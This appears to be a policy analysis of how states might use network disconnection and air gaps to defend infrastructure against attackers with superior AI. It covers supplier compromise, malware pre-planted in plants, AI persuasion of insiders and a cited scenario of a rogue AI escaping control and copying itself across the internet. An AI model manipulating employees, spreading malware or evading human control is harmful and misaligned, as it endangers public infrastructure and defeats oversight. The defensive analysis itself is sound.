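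Copies abroad don't protect the connections people need to use them. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, who couldn't reach online services through its network wherever the servers were. Keeping copies abroad also doesn't help if the same administrators can delete all of them. When an attack took down the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers in December 2024, a pro-Russian group claimed that it had also wiped backups in Poland. Ukraine restored the registers over the following weeks, so some usable copy must have survived, but the danger is real. A foreign copy needs separate passwords and older versions that nobody can overwrite from the home country.

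Storing copies abroad works better than isolating systems at home when the state wants to save information, the most likely threat to it is bombing or occupation, and a reliable ally is willing to host it. This approach suits population registers, tax records and bank balances. It wouldn't protect a water supply, because a copy of a pump's control program in Luxembourg can't move water in Tallinn.

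A small state whose allies have the best AI models may be safer keeping its records in clouds run by those allies' companies, where the defenders have better AI than it could run at home. But a state that used clouds run by a rival's companies would be handing its records over, and the rival's government could order the companies to cut it off. China and Iran are in that position with American clouds. One flaw in any large cloud could also expose many governments at once.

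A country with suitable allies can still use both methods. If the chance of losing the home copy in a war is 20%, the chance of losing access to the foreign one is 10%, and the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 2%. But closing the gateways immediately cuts the link to the foreign copy, so the home copy has to be complete enough to run public services alone until they reopen. Officials also have to record every birth, sale and payment during the closure and send those changes abroad, by courier if necessary, or the foreign copy will be months out of date when they need it.

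## How far disconnection blunts a superior AI

People planned the known attacks on isolated systems. An attacker with superior AI could study targets faster than people can, try more of them at once and react sooner to the defender. Disconnection almost entirely removes some of these advantages but hardly affects others. How much it helps depends largely on whether the state isolates a single plant or disconnects the whole country at its borders.

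The evidence is uneven too. An effect is called "shown" if a published case or test has demonstrated it, "inferred" if it follows from such cases, and "speculative" if it depends on an ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

| Attacker's advantage | Isolated plant | Closed international gateways | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on the people who carry data in | Lost from abroad, kept by software already in the country | Shown for human attackers, inferred for AI |
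| Probing many targets at once | Needs a delivery to each site | Lost from abroad, kept from hacked machines inside | Inferred |
| Live direction | Lost, or delayed by days | Survives on exempted and unofficial links | Shown for plants, inferred for countries |
| Access gained earlier | Remains | Remains | Shown |
| Compromised suppliers | Remain | Remain | Shown for single targets, inferred for a whole industry |
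| Manipulated insiders | Remain | Remain, but are harder to reach from abroad | Persuasion shown, recruitment by AI speculative |
| Malware that decides for itself | Could replace live direction | Could replace live direction | Fixed instructions shown, AI inside malware speculative |

### What the attacker loses

Suppose experts need 60 days to prepare an attack, and the software then needs 26 days, the median for Stuxnet, to reach its first computer. The whole attack takes 86 days. If an AI does the preparation in one day, the total falls to 27 days. Preparation is 60 times as fast, but the whole attack is only about three times as fast, and even faster preparation couldn't bring the total below 26 days. This assumes the AI can't also speed up delivery, perhaps by choosing better carriers.

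Disconnection makes it harder to probe many targets. An attacker could try every connected waterworks in a country with little effort, but reaching an isolated one takes a contractor, an employee or a hardware component to carry the attack in, and AI probably doesn't greatly reduce the money or effort that requires. A contractor who visits ten plants could still infect all ten.

Live direction matters because AI agents work largely by trial and error. On a connected network, an agent can try a command, read the error message and try again within seconds. An agent that needs 200 attempts would take nearly four years if its only link were a memory stick that made one round trip a week. It would have to practise on a copy of the plant instead, which requires knowing how the plant is set up.

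Better reasoning can't replace knowledge of a particular plant. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, written for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that even a superintelligence would remain within the constraints of computation, information theory and physics. Suppose a plant's ten pumps are wired to ten controllers in an order that appears only in its own drawings. An AI with no other evidence could only guess among about 3.6 million possible arrangements (10!). A stolen drawing would reveal the order, so the plant has to guard its drawings, including the copies its contractors keep, as carefully as its passwords.

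### What the attacker keeps

An attacker can use its AI before a country disconnects. If it breaks into a hundred waterworks in the spring and leaves software in each, it keeps much of the benefit of mass probing after the country isolates them in the autumn. Stuxnet kept running after Iran blocked its servers, which shows that planted software can outlast a disconnection. Test results and falling prices make it fairly safe to infer that AI will let attackers prepare far more sites in advance.

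Suppliers have to stay online to do business, so an attacker can use its AI against them at full speed and wait for their normal deliveries to carry the attack into the disconnected network. Stuxnet's makers reached Natanz through contractors. We can infer from such cases that an attacker might reach a whole industry through its suppliers, which would be much more serious.

Malware that contains its own AI model is more speculative. Stuxnet followed fixed instructions, which changes to the plant could make useless. Malware with a capable model could examine the plant and adapt its plan without contacting anyone, which would restore much of the attacker's ability to adjust the attack across an air gap. But a capable model needs gigabytes of memory and a lot of computation. The small computers that control pumps generally couldn't run one, so it would have to run on the larger machines in the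 control room. Engineers can limit which programs those machines run and watch for unexplained load.

The attackers would also have a reason to hesitate, because they, like Stuxnet's makers, couldn't stop the program even if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire.

### Persuading people inside

People can carry an attack into a plant knowingly or unknowingly, and AI is already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

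Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words a message, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If disconnection means an AI can reach an employee only through an occasional short message or a human go-between, the AI would probably lose this advantage.

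None of this shows that an AI could recruit an insider. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and the most anyone could lose was £1. Nobody asked them to break the law, deceive colleagues or risk prison. The AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. A recruiter might therefore have to persuade an insider again within months, though money and blackmail may hold people longer than arguments do.

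The study is not entirely reassuring, however, because a recruiter doesn't need to shift the average employee. If one employee in 10,000 would agree, an AI that talked to all 20,000 people in an industry would find two, and average shifts in opinion don't reveal that rate. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which suggests that tricking an employee into bringing in a fake update may be easier than recruiting one to do it knowingly, and the attacker would benefit just as much.

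Requiring several people to act together makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by turning employees. If the attacker has a 5% chance of turning any one employee, the chance of turning two particular employees is 0.25%, provided they decide independently. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's full report, quotes their view that persuasion is a "highly uncertain" means of attack and that needing to persuade more people compounds the chance of failure. The commentary describes this defense as promising but uncertain to work against a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable because one forged order from the director could fool both employees at once.

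The commentary also recommends letting fewer people control vital infrastructure, which conflicts with manual operation. If a power company trains 840 people to operate breakers by hand, an attacker could try to recruit any of them. Still, each can reach only a few substations, so one recruit would do much less damage than an intruder in the central control room.

### Two hundred isolated sites

A simple model shows what isolation does for a whole country. Suppose a state isolates 200 waterworks and an attacker with superior AI still has a 1% chance of breaching each one. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

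1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

but the expected number is only 200 × 0.01 = 2. A government that promised no breaches would probably break its promise. A government that could repair five waterworks at once would be overwhelmed less than 2% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. At 5%, the attacker would breach ten sites on average, and the chance of six or more breaches would be 94%. A modest improvement in the attacker's methods could therefore make it very likely that the repair crews would be overwhelmed.

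Independence between sites matters even more. Suppose instead that all 200 sites depend on one supplier, and the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising that supplier and, through it, every site.

| Assumption | Expected breaches | At least one | Ten or more | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% at each site | 2 | 87% | About 1 in 25,000 | Practically impossible |
| Independent, 5% at each site | 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% | Practically impossible |
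| One shared supplier, 1% | 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four suppliers with 50 sites each, 1% | 2 | About 4% | About 4% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared supplier and independent breaches, 1% each | About 4 | 87% | 1% | 1% |

With a shared supplier, the average is still two breaches, but usually there are none, and one time in a hundred all 200 waterworks in the country fail. With four suppliers, a failure is about four times as likely, but it would almost always be limited to 50 sites. That is better for a country that could cope with losing 50 waterworks but not 200.

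Real countries have both kinds of risk, as in the last row. The shared supplier hardly changes the chance of at least one breach, so a government that watched only that number would miss the danger. Sites also share things other than suppliers. China's power companies buy from one list of approved security devices, and plants anywhere may use the same contractor or follow the same flawed instructions. A superior AI might be especially good at finding such connections, though this is speculative.

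### Dominance through AI

Some writers expect superior AI to affect much more than the security of waterworks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons, such as missile defenses, drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, faster than anyone else, and might even escape nuclear retaliation.

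Disconnection would help against only the last of these. It might stop a rival from turning off the water, but it wouldn't stop a drone attack, which doesn't require access to the target's network.

The paper's own remedy is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects and, ideally, agree on ways to inspect them. Hendrycks and Khoja report several objections. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn of attacks based on poor intelligence. David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems that do AI research on their own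 could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself.

The size of the lead also determines what disconnection can achieve. If the defender is a few months behind, it can isolate its plants until its own AI is as good as the attacker's was, then use that AI to find and fix the same flaws. The attacker's AI will have improved by then, but some of its older attacks will no longer work. If the lead keeps growing, isolation only delays the danger.

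Isolating a waterworks is also less provocative than isolating an AI laboratory, unless a rival suspects that the state is preparing to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects from sabotage so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation.

Other strategists put resilience first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the race. That paper addresses a leading AI power, but a state that is behind has even more reason to prefer a strategy that doesn't depend on winning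 the race.

### Shutting down the internet against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines an extreme form of disconnection. He asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop an AI that had escaped human control and was copying itself around the world. He considers three ways:

- The large "Tier 1" networks that form the internet's backbone could withdraw their routes. Most of them are probably outside the United States, which would need to control nearly all of them at once.
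- The 12 organizations that run the root of the name system could shut it down. Nine are American and the others are in allied countries, so this may be more feasible. But an AI could use numerical addresses and do without names.
- Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the stations where undersea cables land. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

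Vermeer concludes that these measures could hinder or contain a rogue AI but wouldn't destroy it. People would have to do that by other means, without the internet to coordinate their work.

A state defending against a rival's AI has an easier task than one facing Vermeer's rogue AI, because it needs to close only its own borders. Vermeer notes that withdrawing the routes of American Tier 1 providers might cut the United States off from the rest of the world. The rival's AI also probably depends on large data centres in its own country, so disconnection would separate it from most of its computing power. But copies already running on hacked or rented computers inside the defending state could, like Vermeer's rogue AI, still reach one another over the domestic network, and defenders would have to find them.

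A government may not know at first which of these situations it is in. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. This matters because closing the gateways makes sense against an attacker abroad, but much less against one whose software runs mainly on domestic computers. Dividing the national network into sections would help more in that case.

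### Isolated command and retaliation

A state that can't stop an attack may still deter it by being able to strike back. RAND's Jim Mitre warned the US Senate that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people in every area, might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate in kind (reported in The Washington Times, 2025).

Disconnection is a poor defense against that threat. A state's hackers need a route to their targets, and closing the gateways cuts off their remote control channels as well as the enemy's. To still be able to retaliate, the state would have to station people and equipment abroad beforehand or keep a few carefully guarded links open.

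Nuclear forces are a better candidate for isolation because their orders don't need to cross the public internet. In Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence*, Rob Kittinger of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies urges the United States to physically isolate its command-and-control systems and to plan for surprise attacks designed by another country's AI. The argument is that an attacker who can't be sure of blocking the order to retaliate has to assume that retaliation will come. Isolation therefore deters an attacker who believes the order could get through, even if nobody ever tests whether it would.

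Kittinger recommends isolation but doesn't show that retaliation would survive. Leaders still need reliable warning of an attack, the order to retaliate has to reach submarines and missile crews over some link, and the weapons have to get past missile defenses. An air gap protects the computers that handle the order from a remote intruder, but it doesn't stop jamming, sabotaged parts, false sensor readings or the missile defenses that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. One of Kittinger's own scenarios is a first strike that wrecks the American power grid with an electromagnetic pulse, which doesn't travel over a network either. It is reasonable to infer that isolation preserves the ability to give the order, but the claim that it preserves retaliation as a whole is speculative.

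### Disconnecting most things for good

In a blog post, *The Galactica option*, Sloan (2026) would disconnect far more than command systems. He doubts that most things need to be online, giving refrigerators, cars and electricity substations as examples. He thinks many of them were connected simply because they could be. He accepts that an air gap isn't foolproof but claims that it improves security "by about 1000X".

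That number is a guess, and the outcome for the 200 waterworks depends heavily on it. Suppose an attacker with superior AI could breach 60% of them, or 120 sites, while they are connected. If disconnection cut breaches a thousandfold, the expected number would fall to 0.12, so most campaigns wouldn't breach any site. If it cut them 60-fold, the expected number would be two. Published cases aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer, because nobody knows how many attempts on isolated sites have failed.

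Sloan's argument is stronger for things that never needed a connection. Leaving a refrigerator offline has almost no downside and requires no decision in a crisis. Substations are harder to isolate because they need a link to a control centre, though a dedicated network like China's can provide it.

The commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's report expresses much less confidence in air gaps, because Stuxnet has already crossed one. Stuxnet does show that an air gap can't guarantee safety, but it took too much preparation to show that crossing one is easy. The commentary is also about a larger danger, a superintelligence that takes over the world, and a defense that fails against that could still be worth having against a rival state.

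### When the target cuts itself off

A state that disconnects may cause some of the harm its attacker intends. If a rival wants to damage a country's trade, frighten its investors and cut its people off from the world, closing the country's internet gateways achieves much of this without a successful intrusion.

A breach can lead the victim to shut down its own services, as Colonial Pipeline did when it stopped fuel deliveries after the 2021 breach of its office systems. No published case shows one state deliberately provoking another into closing its network, so the danger at that scale is inferred, but attackers would be tempted because the target could lose far more than they spend. Suppose a burst of visible probing costs 100,000 and makes the target isolate its power and water controls for ten days, at 2 million a day. The target loses 20 million, or 200 times what the attacker spent.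 If it instead closes the whole country's gateways for ten days at 40 million a day, roughly the upper estimate of Iran's direct losses, it loses 400 million. The attacker could repeat this every month and choose the worst moment, such as the week before an election.

Lohn points out that an aggressor in cyberspace may gain influence even as an attack becomes less likely. He also counts the frustration of working in air-gapped facilities among the consequences of a balance that favours offense. By that measure, a country that disconnects in every crisis loses something even if nobody breaks in.

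Disconnecting a whole country helps an attacker that wants general economic harm. But if the attacker wants a port to lose power on the night its troops land, isolation denies it that, and a few weeks of lost trade are a poor substitute. The harm from isolation is also mostly reversible, since staff can reconnect a link in minutes, while replacing ruined controllers can take months.

Vermeer proposes a test for a more drastic measure, setting off nuclear weapons in space to wreck the electronics an AI depends on. The detonations must reduce the AI's ability to act more than they reduce people's ability to respond. Isolating a water plant's controls passes a similar test fairly easily if the plant can run alone, because the attacker loses its route in and customers keep their water. Closing the national internet gateways often fails it, because defenders also lose updates, warnings and foreign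 AI tools.

The objection is therefore strong against national closure and weak against isolating vital controls. A state can weaken it further by separating those controls permanently, because a bluff then has no effect. Where permanent separation is impractical, the state could hold unannounced isolation drills, which would give staff practice and make it harder for outsiders to tell a drill from an alarm. The state should also decide in advance what evidence ends an isolation, so that a few easy probes can't prolong it indefinitely.

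### Warned and surprised states

Suppose the attacker has already planted software in 40 of the 200 waterworks. If the state is taken by surprise and isolates all 200 at once, those 40 are still compromised. With several months' warning, it can search for the software before isolating them. If it finds and removes the software at 60% of the compromised sites, it clears 24 and leaves 16. It can also rebuild the 50 most important waterworks from clean copies, which doesn't require finding the software first.

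A state caught off guard that hasn't mapped its plants' connections may also cause the outage the attacker wanted, because some plants will stop when staff cut the cables. Vermeer likewise expects an internet shutdown without preparation to cause "massive economic harm". Such a state may be wiser to block remote logins everywhere and fully isolate only the plants that have practised isolation.

Researchers disagree about how much warning a state would get. Abecassis argues that automated AI research could advance rapidly within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years before it produces superintelligence. Only the slow end of that range would leave time to rebuild the networks of thousands of plants. The commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's report similarly criticizes their safeguards for needing repeated and thorough evaluation, which may take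 years. If so, a state has to start before it sees any sign of a breakthrough, and it should begin with measures that are useful whether or not one comes, such as offline backups and a complete list of connections.

### Large and small economies

A closure hurts a small trading country more than a large one, relative to output. In an invented example, a large economy produces 10 billion a day and loses 5% of that when it closes its gateways, because most of its suppliers, customers and online services are at home. A small one produces 500 million a day and loses 25%. In a month, the large economy loses 15 billion, or 0.4% of its annual output, while the small one loses 3.75 billion, or 2%. The same threat therefore gives an attacker about five times as much leverage over the small country.

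Repeated closures would widen the difference. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. If a monthlong closure every year permanently reduced output by those percentages, after ten years the large economy would be about 4% smaller than it would have been without the closures, and the small one about 18% smaller. The real gap would probably be narrower, because companies make up some lost sales after the links reopen.

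A country's size also changes the risk to its isolated plants. A small country with ten waterworks and a 1% chance of a breach at each has about a 10% chance of any breach, but each breach takes out a tenth of its plants. With 200 independent sites at the same risk, losing a tenth is practically impossible. Small countries are also more likely to buy all their equipment from one foreign supplier, which makes a complete failure more likely.

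Ten plants are much easier to inspect, rebuild and staff than 200, and allies can lend a small country people and spare equipment. A small country should probably isolate its vital plants permanently, buy from at least two suppliers where it can, and keep its gateways open unless an attack from abroad is doing more harm than closing them would. A large economy with its own payment system, app stores and cloud companies can realistically consider closing its gateways, at least for a few weeks.
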